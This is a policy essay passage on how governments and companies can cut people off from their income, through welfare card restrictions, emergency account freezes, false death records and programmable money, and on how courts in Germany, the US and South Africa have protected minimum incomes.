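The government points to its community consultations, in which, officials told the 2024 inquiry, just over half of the people consulted wanted to leave income management and almost as many wanted to stay. But both groups wanted to be able to choose, and a voluntary scheme would have let them. The human rights committee, which had a Labor chair, recommended a voluntary scheme in the Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into Compulsory Income Management* (2024), but the government had not responded two years later.

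Deadlines help explain why the two schemes fared differently. The Cashless Debit Card was due to end in December 2022 unless the government acted to continue it. The older scheme had no general expiry date, so its opponents had to persuade a government to abolish it, and removing its remaining deadlines has made that harder.

The people affected also had few votes. About 93% of them live in the Northern Territory, which elects two of the 150 members of the House of Representatives. Klein and Markham estimated in 2024 that compulsory income management covered around 36% of working-age Indigenous people in the territory but less than 0.2% of working-age adults nationally. Unlike many Venezuelans, cardholders could vote, protest and testify to parliament without risking their payments. But neither major party needed their support, and most other voters had no personal reason to object.

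If AI did most paid work, a rule based on long-term unemployment would cover most voters, and a government would struggle to keep it against their wishes. It would be easier to restrict the spending of a smaller group, such as young people or the residents of one region, and leave everyone else's payments unchanged.

### Restrictions in Germany and the United States

Other countries now use similar controls. Germany has introduced a payment card for asylum seekers that limits how much cash they can withdraw. In the United States, federal waivers in 2025 and 2026 let some states stop people from buying certain foods, such as soft drinks, with SNAP benefits, which help poor households buy groceries. SNAP already paid only for food, so the waivers tightened an existing restriction, while the German card replaced money that people could spend as they liked. Asylum seekers cannot vote in German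 national elections. SNAP recipients who are citizens can vote, but they are a minority of the electorate, as cardholders are in Australia.

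## Frozen accounts and programmable money

Australia's cards control what people can buy, but governments can also stop someone from spending anything. In February 2022, without a judge's prior approval, Canadian financial institutions froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products because they or the police believed the owners were involved in illegal protests.

Freezing or closing an account is one way to cut people off from their money. An official can also change a record that banks and agencies rely on, for example by listing a living person as dead, and each bank or agency may then turn that person away. The issuer of a digital currency can also program the money to expire or to work only in certain shops.

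### Canada's emergency order

In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of trucks and other vehicles into Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a vaccine requirement for truckers crossing the border. They blocked streets around parliament for about three weeks, and others blockaded border crossings. On February 14, Justin Trudeau's government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before.

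The next day it issued the *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022). Banks, credit unions, insurers, payment companies and crowdfunding sites had to stop serving any "designated person", which meant anyone "directly or indirectly" doing something that the government's new emergency regulations prohibited. The order did not name these people. Institutions had to keep checking whether they held such people's property and report any they found to the police or the intelligence service. Customers could not sue an institution for complying.

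The regulations prohibited joining or traveling to a gathering likely to lead to a breach of the peace. They also prohibited giving property to participants. The Federal Court of Appeal pointed out in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) that this covered giving food or water to a peaceful protester while others disrupted traffic. On paper, a bank therefore had to freeze the account of anyone who gave such help.

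### How names reached the banks

In practice, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, gave financial institutions information about a much smaller group of roughly 57 people and organizations. Some of the information came from criminal investigations by the Ottawa and Ontario police, and some concerned vehicles parked in downtown Ottawa. The RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) described the people on its list as "influencers" in the protest and vehicle owners or drivers who did not want to leave. It also said the force had never given banks a list of donors.

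Denis Beaudoin, who oversaw these measures for the RCMP, testified that officers had phoned some people before passing on their names, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Many of them said they were at the blockades and were not leaving, and the officers told them about the emergency measures. But Beaudoin said in an affidavit that nobody had contacted the suspects in the local forces' criminal investigations before sharing their information.

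Banks also had to identify designated people themselves, and the order did not explain how. The RCMP advised them to "leverage the news" and use public information, including social media. Isabelle Jacques, a finance department official, told parliament's *Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency* (2022) that most freezes were based on police information, though some institutions had acted on their own checks.

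Jacques said the frozen products held about C$8 million, of which C$3.8 million was at a payment company. Her figure of 280 may be higher than the appeal court's count of about 257 accounts because it also included credit cards and lines of credit. Institutions began lifting the freezes on February 21, after the RCMP updated its information, and had lifted all of them by February 24, so no freeze under the order could have lasted more than about nine days. Some accounts stayed frozen longer because of separate court orders or proceedings, according to banking industry testimony to the House of Commons of Canada.

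A nine-day freeze could be long enough for Dana to miss her rent. The order let most existing insurance policies continue but did not exempt money for food or housing. It also applied to joint accounts, so a protester's spouse could lose access even if the spouse had stayed away from Ottawa. The government's lawyers argued that an exception for joint account holders would have made the order easy to evade.

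It was unclear who was responsible for a freeze. Jacques said the government had not frozen any accounts. The RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) said financial institutions had the "onus" to decide what to freeze. The banks said they had done what the law required. The order gave customers no procedure for challenging a freeze.

### Why nobody went to a judge first

When asked why the government had not used court orders, Jacques replied that provincial courts could freeze accounts under the Criminal Code but the federal government could not, and that the situation was extraordinary. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Beaudoin acknowledged that the RCMP could have sought a court order. He said the only new ability the emergency law gave police was to share information with banks.

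Going to court would have forced the police to show evidence against each person, which was probably manageable with about 57 names. Ontario's Superior Court had already issued injunctions against the truck horns in Ottawa and the blockade of the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest crossing to the United States.

The government had reason to worry about violence. At a blockade in Alberta, police seized 14 firearms and arrested four people whom prosecutors charged with conspiracy to commit murder. But the government's lawyers said the order's sole purpose was to discourage people from taking part in prohibited activities. It was meant to pressure people who needed their bank accounts, not to preserve evidence or recover stolen money.

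It is hard to say how well the account freezes worked. The protests lost momentum after the freezes began, but police also arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles between February 17 and 21.

### The courts disagree about what a freeze is

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency to justify using the act. A public inquiry had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Mosley also found that the freezes violated section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable search and seizure. He reasoned that freezing an account was a "seizure" (JURIST, 2024) and that the "bare belief" police needed before accounts could be frozen was too low a standard (Canadian Lawyer).

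In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling against the government but rejected his reasoning about the freezes. The court held that section 8 protects privacy rather than property, so taking someone's property counts as a seizure only if it also intrudes on their privacy as part of an investigation. The freezes made money temporarily unavailable but revealed nothing about its owners.

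The appeal court objected instead to the duty to give customers' financial information to the police. Canadian courts presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable, so the government had to justify these searches. It failed because no neutral party had to approve them, banks needed only a "reason to believe" that a customer was involved, and customers could not seek a review. The judges called the suggestion that banks might rely on news and social media "troubling in the extreme."

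The appeal ruling leaves a gap in protection for people who depend on one payment. If it stands, a government facing a genuine emergency could freeze Dana's account without a judge's approval, and this would not violate section 8 as long as the government did not also search her financial records.

Other rights might still protect her. The appeal court found that the emergency regulations violated freedom of expression because they made criminals of peaceful protesters. A freeze that relied on equally broad rules would be open to the same objection. Saskatchewan argued that the Canadian Bill of Rights, a federal statute, requires due process before the government can freeze an account. The court declined to decide this because the two men in the case who had lost access to their accounts had not raised the argument, and Saskatchewan was not a party.

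On October 22, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals on issues raised by two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The Court could clarify when governments may freeze accounts, or it could leave that question open by deciding the case on whether there was an emergency.

### Living people in a file of the dead

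In April 2025 the Trump administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the Social Security Administration's file of people who have died. The immigrants had lawfully received Social Security numbers while they had temporary permission to stay in the United States, but the administration had since revoked that permission.

Banks, credit agencies and government programs use the Social Security Administration's death file to prevent fraud, so a person falsely listed in it can lose both a bank account and benefits. Officials intended this effect when they added living immigrants to the file, hoping it would make them leave the country. Leland Dudek, then the agency's acting head, told staff that the change would end these people's financial lives. The White House said the people listed had links to terrorism or criminal records. The agency began calling the file a list of "ineligible"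 people, though organizations that used it still expected it to list dead people.

A false death record can do more damage than a frozen account because it affects every institution that checks death records, so opening an account at another bank may not help. Banks can also act against the person without receiving an order, so there may be no order to challenge in court.

People whom the agency lists by mistake can take identification to a Social Security office, have the record corrected and get a letter to show their bank. This procedure is much less useful to someone whom officials listed on purpose, and an immigrant who fears deportation has good reason to avoid a federal office.

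The death file is useful because it makes it harder for criminals to collect dead people's pensions. A law could require officials to have evidence of death before adding someone, and to notify the person at their last known address, so that anyone still alive would have a chance to object before the payments stopped.

### How money can enforce its own rules

Programmable money is digital money whose units carry rules on when, where or for what people can spend them. Suppose $500 of Dana's monthly payment came with a rule that she had to spend it on food by the end of the month. When she paid at a shop, the system would take these steps:

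1. Check that the money belongs to Dana and that she approved the payment.
2. Compare the date with the expiry date.
3. Look up the shop's identity number on a list of approved food stores.
4. Transfer the money if it passes every check, usually removing the rule so that the shop can spend it freely.

If Dana had spent only $420 by the deadline, the system would return the other $80 to the fund or cancel it. A shop on the list might also sell beer, so blocking particular products would require information from the checkout, as it does with Australia's cards. A rule in the money, unlike a rule in an account, can still apply after Dana sends the money to her sister.

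In the best-known real example of programmable money, the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each (about $30) in October 2020. The money was in e-CNY, the central bank's digital currency. Winners had about a week to spend it at roughly 3,400 participating shops, and the city took back whatever was left. This showed that a digital currency could be made to expire and be restricted to certain shops. But the money was a gift to promote the currency, and recipients did not need it to live on.

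China has also paid some public employees' wages in e-CNY. Some moved the money straight to ordinary accounts because e-CNY paid no interest. Banks have paid interest on it since January 2026. These workers could avoid any inconvenience in the e-CNY system as long as they could transfer their wages out. A government that wanted its limits to last would have to block such transfers, as Shenzhen did with its gift.

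The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a digital euro would prohibit programmable money, which it defines as money that people can use only for certain goods or before a certain date. It would allow conditional payments, such as an automatic rent payment on the first of each month. The difference is whether the payer or the issuer of the money sets the condition.

The proposal also includes offline payments between two nearby devices, such as phones. Banks and the central bank would see when people loaded money onto a device or took it off, but not the details of the payments. Someone with an offline balance could therefore keep buying groceries for a while after losing access to an account. However, the central bank could cap that balance.

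### American stablecoins and the power to freeze them

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to create or promote a central bank digital currency. Supporters of the ban argue that such a currency would let the government monitor and control people's spending. A later president could revoke the order, and in July 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to write the ban into law.

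The same month, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins. These are privately issued digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The act requires issuers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens, or block transfers, when they receive a lawful order. It takes effect no later than January 2027.

Freezing a stablecoin is technically simple. The issuer adds an address to a blocked list, and the token's software blocks any transfer from it. The owner then cannot spend the tokens, even from a private wallet with no bank involved. Banning a government digital currency therefore does not prevent the government from stopping digital payments.

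As safeguards, the GENIUS Act requires that an order identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Canada's emergency order would have had trouble meeting these standards, since it named nobody and offered no review. But under the Act, a federal agency as well as a court can issue an order, and the review can come after the freeze. An issuer's own terms may also let it freeze tokens without any order.

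### The case for fast action

If a bank had to wait for a judge before freezing an account, it would often be too late to stop a thief, who can empty the account in minutes. Sanctions have a similar problem, because people who know a freeze is coming can move their assets abroad. Limits coded into money can also be useful. A person with a gambling problem might choose them, as some people in Cape York choose restricted accounts.

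The need for speed justifies a brief freeze better than a long one. A law could let police or a bank hold suspicious money for 48 hours, for example, and require a judge to approve anything longer. Speed is also a weaker justification when the authorities want to discourage future conduct. Canada's government waited more than two weeks after the trucks reached Ottawa before it issued its order.

### Which safeguards would help Dana

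Each of the usual safeguards works better against some of these powers than others.

| Safeguard | Against a frozen account | Against a false record | Against limits in the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's approval in advance | Strong, if emergency laws cannot bypass it | Strong, but only if the law covers changes to records | Weak, if a statute imposes the limits on everyone |
| A protected minimum balance | Strong for basic needs | Weak, because new payments may stop | Strong, if the minimum has to be free of limits |
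| Several payment channels | Weak, if one order covers them all | Weak, if they all use the same record | Strong, if one of them pays ordinary money |
| Cash | Helps until it runs out | Helps until it runs out | Strong, if people can withdraw it freely |

**Prior judicial approval** makes the authorities justify each freeze before it does any harm. The appeal court listed it among the safeguards Canada could have required before banks and police shared information, along with a higher standard of suspicion and a way to challenge mistakes. The court also suggested barring police from using the information in prosecutions unless a court agreed. A judge can still approve a weak application, especially after hearing only from the police, so Dana would also need a prompt hearing of her own. Courts have treated hearings before benefits end as a separate question.

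**A protected minimum balance** would limit the damage when a judge or an official makes a mistake. Since 2011, a US rule has required banks to protect up to two months of directly deposited federal benefits when a private creditor obtains an order against an account. If such a rule covered Dana's income, she could keep up to $4,000 of whatever remained in her account. But the rule has exceptions for debts to the federal government, which is the payer she might most need protection from.

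Even strict security measures can leave people a minimum to live on. Since 2002 the United Nations has let governments release money frozen under its terrorism sanctions to pay for food, rent and medicine. Canada could have made the same exception for protesters with frozen accounts.

**Several payment channels** protect Dana from a technical failure or a mistake at one bank. They are less useful against a government, because an order can cover every regulated channel, as Canada's did, including companies handling virtual currency. Still, an official would find it harder to cut Dana off unnoticed if her money came through an independent bank than through a government-run wallet like Venezuela's.

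**Cash** is the only money that nobody can freeze remotely. It also works during a power cut and for people without phones. But criminals value these features too, and Dana could lose her savings in a burglary. Her income would probably still arrive electronically, so she would have only the cash she had withdrawn before the freeze. A right to collect a basic amount in cash at a post office would protect her for longer, if the clerk did not have to check her name against the same faulty record.

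## Whether courts protect income guarantees in Germany, the United States and South Africa

In November 2025, many of the about 42 million Americans who qualified for food benefits did not receive them on time because Congress had not passed a budget. Nobody disputed their eligibility. Social Security pensions arrived as usual because they were funded under a different law, and judges had trouble making up for this difference in funding.

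What a court can do for someone like Dana depends on which kind of legal protection her payment has.

| Protection | What it can prevent | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right to a minimum | Legislators paying less than people need to live | Cuts down to that minimum |
| Property right in accrued benefits | Cuts to benefits that people have already earned | Worse terms for people who have yet to earn any |
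| Right to a hearing before payment stops | An official wrongly cutting off one person | A law that cuts everyone's payment |
| Permanent appropriation | A gap in payments when legislators fail to pass a budget | A law that repeals the appropriation |

### Germany's right to a minimum

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not mention a minimum income. In its *judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010*, the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to one from two articles. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to protect it. According to Bittner's *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World*, the article's drafters were thinking of the Nazis' denial of basic rights. Article 20 makes Germany a social welfare state. The court reasoned that people cannot live in dignity without certain material things, so anyone who cannot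 get them from work, savings or other people has a right to receive them from the state.

The minimum covers food, clothing, housing, heating and health. It also covers some participation in social, cultural and political life, so Dana should have enough for the bus fare to a public meeting.

Germany's parliament must guarantee the minimum in a statute that gives people a claim they can enforce, not just in a line of the budget. The state may not tell people to rely on voluntary help from itself or anyone else. An AI company's promise to support the unemployed would therefore not meet this standard unless recipients had a legal right to the money.

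The Federal Constitutional Court examined how the benefit was calculated much more strictly than the amount itself. Legislators have to estimate real needs from reliable figures, publish their method and justify any departure from it. The court did not set an amount and asked only whether the existing one was "evidently insufficient". It decided that the 2005 rate for a single adult in western Germany, €345 a month plus housing costs, was not.

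The €345 failed this test. The government had started from what poorer households spend, which the court accepted, but had then made deductions it could not justify. It had also set the rate for children under 14 at 60% of the adult rate without finding out what children need. The court gave parliament until the end of 2010 to pass a new law. In the meantime, people with special recurring needs could claim extra money directly under the constitution.

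The new law raised the adult rate by only €5, from €359 to €364. The court had made the legislature explain its figure, but a government can explain how it set a rate and still set it low.

A second ruling, the *judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012*, had a larger effect. The court found that cash benefits for asylum seekers were evidently insufficient because parliament had not changed them since 1993, and it ordered an immediate increase of about half. Asylum seekers cannot vote, so they would have had little chance of winning this increase in parliament.

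### How far Germany can cut the minimum

In 2019 the court considered the case of a warehouse clerk who had told an employer that he would rather work in sales. His job center cut his benefit by 30%, then raised the cut to 60% when he did not use a voucher for a trial in a sales job. A further breach within a year would have ended the benefit entirely, including the payments for rent and health insurance.

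The Federal Constitutional Court's *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019) explains why the judges allowed only the 30% cut. Parliament may require people to look for work and may enforce that duty. But because a sanction takes away money people need for a dignified life, it must help them out of poverty. The judges found it plausible that a 30% cut would do this. They saw no good evidence that larger cuts would, and doubted that someone who had lost the whole benefit would still be able to cooperate.

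The judges also required exceptions for extreme hardship and said the sanction must end early once a person cooperates. The state could still cut benefits entirely, but only if someone refused a real and reasonable job that would pay enough to live on.

Critics see a contradiction in letting the state cut a minimum by nearly a third. The court answers that people can avoid the cut by taking steps that would help them support themselves. This assumes that jobs are available. If AI did most paid work, requiring people to apply for jobs would do little to help them support themselves, so sanctions for not applying would be hard to defend under the court's own reasoning.

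### The stricter rules of 2026

Germany's parliament passed tougher rules in March 2026, and most took effect on July 1. BMAS's *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (2026), a guide from the labor ministry, describes the main changes:

- **Breaking a duty**, such as failing to apply for jobs, now costs 30% of the basic benefit for three months. The first breach used to cost 10% for one month.
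- **Refusing a job** that is ready to start costs the whole basic benefit for one to two months, even the first time. The job center pays the rent directly to the landlord.
- **Missing three appointments in a row** without a good reason makes a person officially "unreachable". The basic benefit stops in the first month. If the person does not appear at the job center by then, the entire claim ends, including rent.

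The rule on job refusals is designed to fit the exception the court allowed. The rule on appointments is harder to reconcile with the 2019 ruling, because attending a meeting does not give claimants an income to live on. The government argues that being reachable is a condition for receiving the benefit at all, so ending the claim is not a larger sanction. If the court accepted this, parliament could get around the 30% limit by making other duties conditions of eligibility.

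In *Die neue Grundsicherung im SGB II*, Osterland (2026) expects wide constitutional debate about the tougher sanctions. Osterland is a judge at Hamburg's social court, which hears benefit disputes. The trade union confederation DGB (2026) doubted that the bill was proportionate.

Under the law's safeguards, job centers are supposed to offer people a conversation before recording a third missed appointment, and must make exceptions for illness and hardship. But *Ciao, Bürgergeld!* (2026), by the campaign group Sanktionsfrei, says that people who miss appointments often have depression or anxiety, and that some can no longer open their mail. They may therefore miss the offer of a conversation too.

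The government could also have trouble providing enough evidence for the sanctions. In 2019 the judges said that the longer sanctions have been in force, the stronger parliament's evidence for them must be. The employment research institute IAB told legislators that the evaluation of the previous rules would not be finished until December 2026, nine months after the vote. The bill also mentioned savings for the federal budget, which would not justify a sanction under the 2019 ruling.

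Sanktionsfrei plans to take test cases to the Constitutional Court. The Left party said in July that it was considering a constitutional challenge (*Linke prüft Verfassungsklage gegen neue Grundsicherung*, 2026). A quarter of the members of parliament can ask the court to review a law directly, but the Left has only about a tenth of the seats. A test case can take years, and the court did not limit the earlier sanctions until more than a decade after they began.

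Lower courts can act sooner. Urgent cases against job centers had already risen sharply in the first half of 2026, before the new rules applied (Danielmeier 2026, *Erstes Halbjahr 2026*). By September, judges had halted some of the job centers' early decisions under the new limits on housing costs, though not in every case (Anhalt 2026, *Sozialgerichte stoppen erste Jobcenter-Bescheide zum neuen Grundsicherungsgeld*). One job center decision had cut a household's housing money by €669.50 a month. The court orders concern housing limits and do not settle whether the new sanctions are constitutional.

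### American pensions are not property

The US Constitution guarantees no minimum income. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the Supreme Court let Maryland cap welfare grants at about $250 a month, however many children a family had.

In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that contributions do not make a Social Security pension the worker's property. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and was receiving $55.60 a month. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal. A 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported on such grounds.

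Nestor lost by five votes to four. The majority held that workers have no "accrued property rights" in Social Security, because Congress must be able to adapt the program as conditions change. Congress had also reserved the power to amend or repeal any part of it. In the majority's view, the Constitution would prevent only a wholly arbitrary cut. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the government was punishing Nestor for his past politics.

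The majority had a point about flexibility, since a pension system that could never reduce a promised benefit might have to raise taxes steeply on younger workers after a recession or a fall in the birth rate. But the ruling also let the government take away a man's pension because he had once belonged to a party, the kind of punishment many Venezuelans feared.

Later cases give Americans more protection against political punishment. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court said that the government may not deny someone a benefit for exercising free speech, even if the person has no right to the benefit. Dana could use this rule if an official stopped her payment because she had criticized the governor, but she would have to prove that motive. The rule would not help her if legislators cut everyone's payment.

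### A hearing before the money stops

In the 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments before giving them a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments. The city had to give its reasons in advance and let recipients speak, present evidence and question witnesses against them. Someone who had not made the original decision had to rule on the case, using only the evidence from the hearing and the relevant law.

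The judges noted that a person who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on while appealing. This would apply even more strongly to Dana. Having to give a lawful reason and defend it also makes it riskier for an official to punish someone.

The Supreme Court soon limited this protection. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing. It weighed the harm to the recipient, the risk of a mistake and the cost of more procedure. Disability insurance does not depend on poverty, so the judges assumed that its recipients were more likely than people on welfare to have other resources. They also thought that medical records left less room for error than disputes over a welfare client's honesty.

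Hearings do not protect recipients against a general cut. In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), food stamp recipients challenged the notice the government gave them of a change in the law that lowered many households' benefits. The Supreme Court held that Congress had given them all the process they were due by passing the law.

### Why the 2025 shutdown stopped food benefits

The US federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, because Congress had not agreed on spending for the new fiscal year. Social Security kept paying about 70 million people because a provision dating from 1939 appropriates the program's payroll tax revenue to its trust fund every year without another vote. Most of the Social Security Administration's staff kept working without pay.

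SNAP, the food program, is also an entitlement, but Congress has to appropriate the money each year, and the law requires the government to reduce benefits if the appropriation is too small. The government paid October's benefits with money already committed. In late October the Department of Agriculture announced that it would not pay benefits for November. Congress had provided a contingency fund, but the department said that it could not legally use this money for ordinary benefits, although its own shutdown plan had suggested a few weeks earlier that it could.

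Cities, nonprofits and states sued. The main events followed within two weeks:

1. On October 31, a federal judge in Rhode Island, John McConnell, ordered the government to use the contingency fund. A judge in Massachusetts also found that it could legally do so.
2. The government agreed to spend the roughly $4.65 billion available, but full benefits for November would cost more than $8 billion. It announced partial payments.
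3. On November 6, McConnell ordered full payment by the next day. He told the government to make up the difference from a fund mainly used for children's meals, which held much more than it needed that month.
4. Some states paid full benefits on November 7. That night, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson temporarily paused McConnell's order so that an appeals court could consider it. The department then told states to undo the full payments.
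5. On November 12, Congress and President Trump ended the shutdown and funded SNAP through September 2026. The Supreme Court never decided whether McConnell could order the transfer.

Partial payments would have hurt some households more than others. A single person's benefit is normally the maximum of $298 a month minus 30% of net income, so someone with a net income of $300 would get $208. The government eventually decided to reduce the maximum by 35%, to about $194, which would leave that person with $104, half the usual amount.

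The government argued that Congress and the executive should decide how to move money between programs. This is a serious objection, because a judge who protects one group with another program's money is making a budget choice. McConnell replied, in effect, that the government had left people hungry when it had lawful ways to pay them. Whoever was right, recipients in some states had their full benefits while others were still waiting, and a court victory could not make up for the meals those others had missed.

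The shutdown shows why it matters whether payments continue when politicians do nothing. The stalemate stopped SNAP but not Social Security, which Congress could still have cut by majority vote. Other arrangements can also keep payments going during a stalemate. Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor elderly and disabled people, continued because Congress had appropriated its first three months of funding in advance. Germany had no approved federal budget for most of 2025, but its benefits continued because the Basic Law lets the government keep meeting legal obligations until a budget passes. Alaska's supreme court has ruled that the state's dividend cannot be funded automatically without a constitutional amendment.

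A permanent appropriation can pay full benefits only if there is enough revenue to fund it. Social Security is funded mostly by taxes on wages, and in 2025 its trustees projected that the retirement trust fund would run out in 2033. Incoming taxes would then cover 77% of benefits. Automation could widen the shortfall by reducing taxable wages.

### Illinois made pensions a contract

Illinois protects its public employees' pensions much better than the federal government protects Social Security benefits. Its 1970 constitution makes membership in a public pension system an enforceable contract and forbids the state to diminish or impair the benefits.

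In 2013, facing a pension shortfall of about $100 billion, Illinois legislators reduced yearly pension increases for retirees and raised the retirement age for younger employees. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in 2015. The state had argued that it could break the contract in an emergency. The court rejected this argument because the state had long known about the problem and had helped cause it by contributing too little. The court also noted that legislators had other options, such as raising taxes, and that the constitution's drafters had written the clause because they feared such cuts.

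The clause leaves taxpayers and users of public services to cover promises that earlier politicians made and did not fund. Legislators had also given employees hired from 2011 onward less generous pensions, which the clause allowed because these employees had not yet joined the pension system. A similar clause for an AI income might protect Dana while leaving her children with much less.

Illinois courts had also held in the 1990s that the clause does not let employees force the state to set aside enough money for pensions each year. Employees can sue for a pension that is due, but they have little power to stop the state from becoming less able to pay. Federal bankruptcy law can also override this kind of protection. In Detroit's bankruptcy, a judge ruled in 2013 that the city could cut pensions despite a clause in Michigan's constitution. American states cannot file for bankruptcy, so Illinois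 cannot cut pensions this way.

### How South Africa's court kept payments going

South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to social security, including assistance for people who cannot support themselves. The state must take reasonable steps to fulfil this right gradually, within its available resources, so courts have to consider what the state can afford.

South Africa's most urgent case concerned the delivery of social grants. In 2012 the social security agency, SASSA, hired a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay them. The Constitutional Court declared the contract invalid in 2013 because of flaws in the bidding, but let it continue so that people would still be paid. SASSA later promised to take over the payments by April 2017, and the court ended its supervision.

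A few weeks before the deadline, SASSA still had no lawful way to pay about 17 million grants. Black Sash, a human rights organization, applied to the Constitutional Court. On March 17, 2017, the court ordered SASSA and the company to keep paying the grants for another 12 months on the same terms. The company had asked for better terms, but the court held that the company had taken on a public duty and could not abandon it.

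The judges also required regular progress reports and appointed independent experts to check them. They told SASSA to protect recipients' personal data, because the company's corporate group had used its position to sell recipients loans and other services. The grants continued, and the post office took over most payments in 2018.

Parliament had already funded the grants, nobody disputed who should get them, and a working payment system existed, so the court only had to keep the parties from stopping payments. Even so, it had to extend an unlawful contract because the government had left it no safe alternative.

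In a 2025 case, two organizations challenged the rules for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government had introduced for unemployed adults during the pandemic. By then the grant paid 370 rand (about $20) a month. Applicants could have no more than 624 rand a month in income and had to apply online, and the government checked their bank accounts. The organizations argued that these rules shut out millions of people who qualified.

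In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's rules unconstitutional, including the ban on paper applications and a definition of income that counted occasional help from relatives. It also ordered the government to plan for increases in the grant and the income limit, both of which inflation had eroded. The government appealed, which normally suspends an order in South Africa until a higher court rules.

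The ruling on applications requires the government to stop excluding people who already qualify. The order to raise the grant goes further, because the government would have to find money that parliament had not provided. Judges have more reason to hesitate over such an order, since they cannot easily weigh a larger grant against clinics or schools that need the same money.

### Do constitutional rights raise spending?

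The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested whether social rights make governments spend more. In *Rights without Resources* (2017), they compared spending on education and health before and after countries wrote rights to these services into their constitutions. They found no significant or sizable increase.

The finding is a reason not to rely on constitutional wording, but it does not show that the rights are useless. Governments may adopt them when they already intend to spend more, or when they don't. The study also covered services rather than cash payments. Above all, national spending is a poor measure of what courts do in individual cases. South Africa's Constitutional Court kept millions of people from losing their income in 2017 without adding to the grants budget. The German ruling of 2019 ended total benefit cuts for people who broke minor duties, but few people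 had faced such cuts.

The legal scholar David Landau (2012) found that when Colombian courts enforced social rights one person at a time, much of the benefit went to middle-class people, who were better able to sue. Poorer people need an organization to bring a case for them, as Black Sash did. Organizations seem to matter for other rights too. Chilton and Versteeg's later work found that rights exercised through groups, such as the right to form a union or a political party, tend to be more effective than rights that individuals hold alone. A group that already has members, money and lawyers can resist a government that ignores the constitution.

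### When a government disobeys or changes the constitution

Judges do not control the treasury or the police, but they can penalize officials who disobey them. After the 2017 crisis, South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the minister responsible, Bathabile Dlamini, to pay part of the legal costs herself. It also asked prosecutors to consider whether she had lied under oath to an inquiry into her role, and she was convicted of perjury in 2022. Judges can also give people a claim that does not depend on new legislation, as the German court did for special needs in 2010.

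These methods work on officials who still expect to answer to the law. They would have been of little use in Venezuela, where the government controlled the courts. Courts also have trouble forcing a legislature to appropriate money, because judges cannot easily punish legislators for how they vote.

A government with a large enough majority can get around a court ruling by changing the constitution. In 2010, after Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a 98% tax on large severance payments to public employees, parliament amended the constitution to remove most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws, and passed the tax again. The court could still review such laws for violations of human dignity, and in 2011 it used this exception to strike down the part of the tax that applied retroactively to payments made up to five years earlier.

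Germany's protection is harder to remove. The Basic Law forbids any amendment that abandons the principles in Articles 1 and 20, the two articles from which the constitutional court derived the right to a minimum income. Politicians could still weaken that right by appointing judges who read it narrowly. In December 2024 the German parliament wrote the court's basic structure into the constitution, including the judges' 12-year terms, so changing it now takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

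## Pullman and other company towns

Private companies have also controlled people's incomes. In 1898, the Illinois Supreme Court ended one such arrangement when it ruled that the Pullman company, which built railroad sleeping cars near Chicago, had no right to own the town where it housed its workers. Residents had relied on the company for wages, homes, water and gas. But the company also needed their labor, which gave them some leverage that people living on AI income would lack.

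### One company as employer and landlord

George Pullman's company bought land in 1880 and built brick homes, shops, churches, schools and a park beside its factory. It hoped attractive surroundings would draw skilled workers and keep them content, but it would not sell them houses there. In *The Strike at Pullman*, Pullman and his vice president, T. H. Wickes, said that selling lots would have let "baneful elements" into the town. By their count, a third of the factory's workers were tenants in 1894, and 563 owned homes elsewhere.

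Pullman had several kinds of power over the same people. The United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, part of a federal investigation, describes the doctor whom the company paid to treat injured workers. He also collected their written accounts of how they had been hurt, urged them to accept the company's settlement offers, and usually testified for the company if they sued.

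A depression in 1893 made this dependence much more costly for workers. Between September 1893 and May 1894, the company cut wages by about 25% on average but left rents and managers' salaries unchanged. According to the United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike*, rents were already 20–25% higher than those for similar homes nearby, not counting the value of the town's appearance and sanitation.

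In testimony reprinted by the Illinois State Museum, George Pullman said that renting homes and employing workers were "in no way tied together." The commission disagreed. Workers were afraid to move out because they expected the company to favor its tenants when work was scarce.

The company did have a reason to cut costs. Orders had collapsed, and by November 1893 its shops employed fewer than 1,100 people, down from an average of about 4,500 the year before. It then took contracts at a loss, which helped bring employment back to nearly 3,300 by April. The housing earned 3.82% a year, less than the 6% the company had planned.

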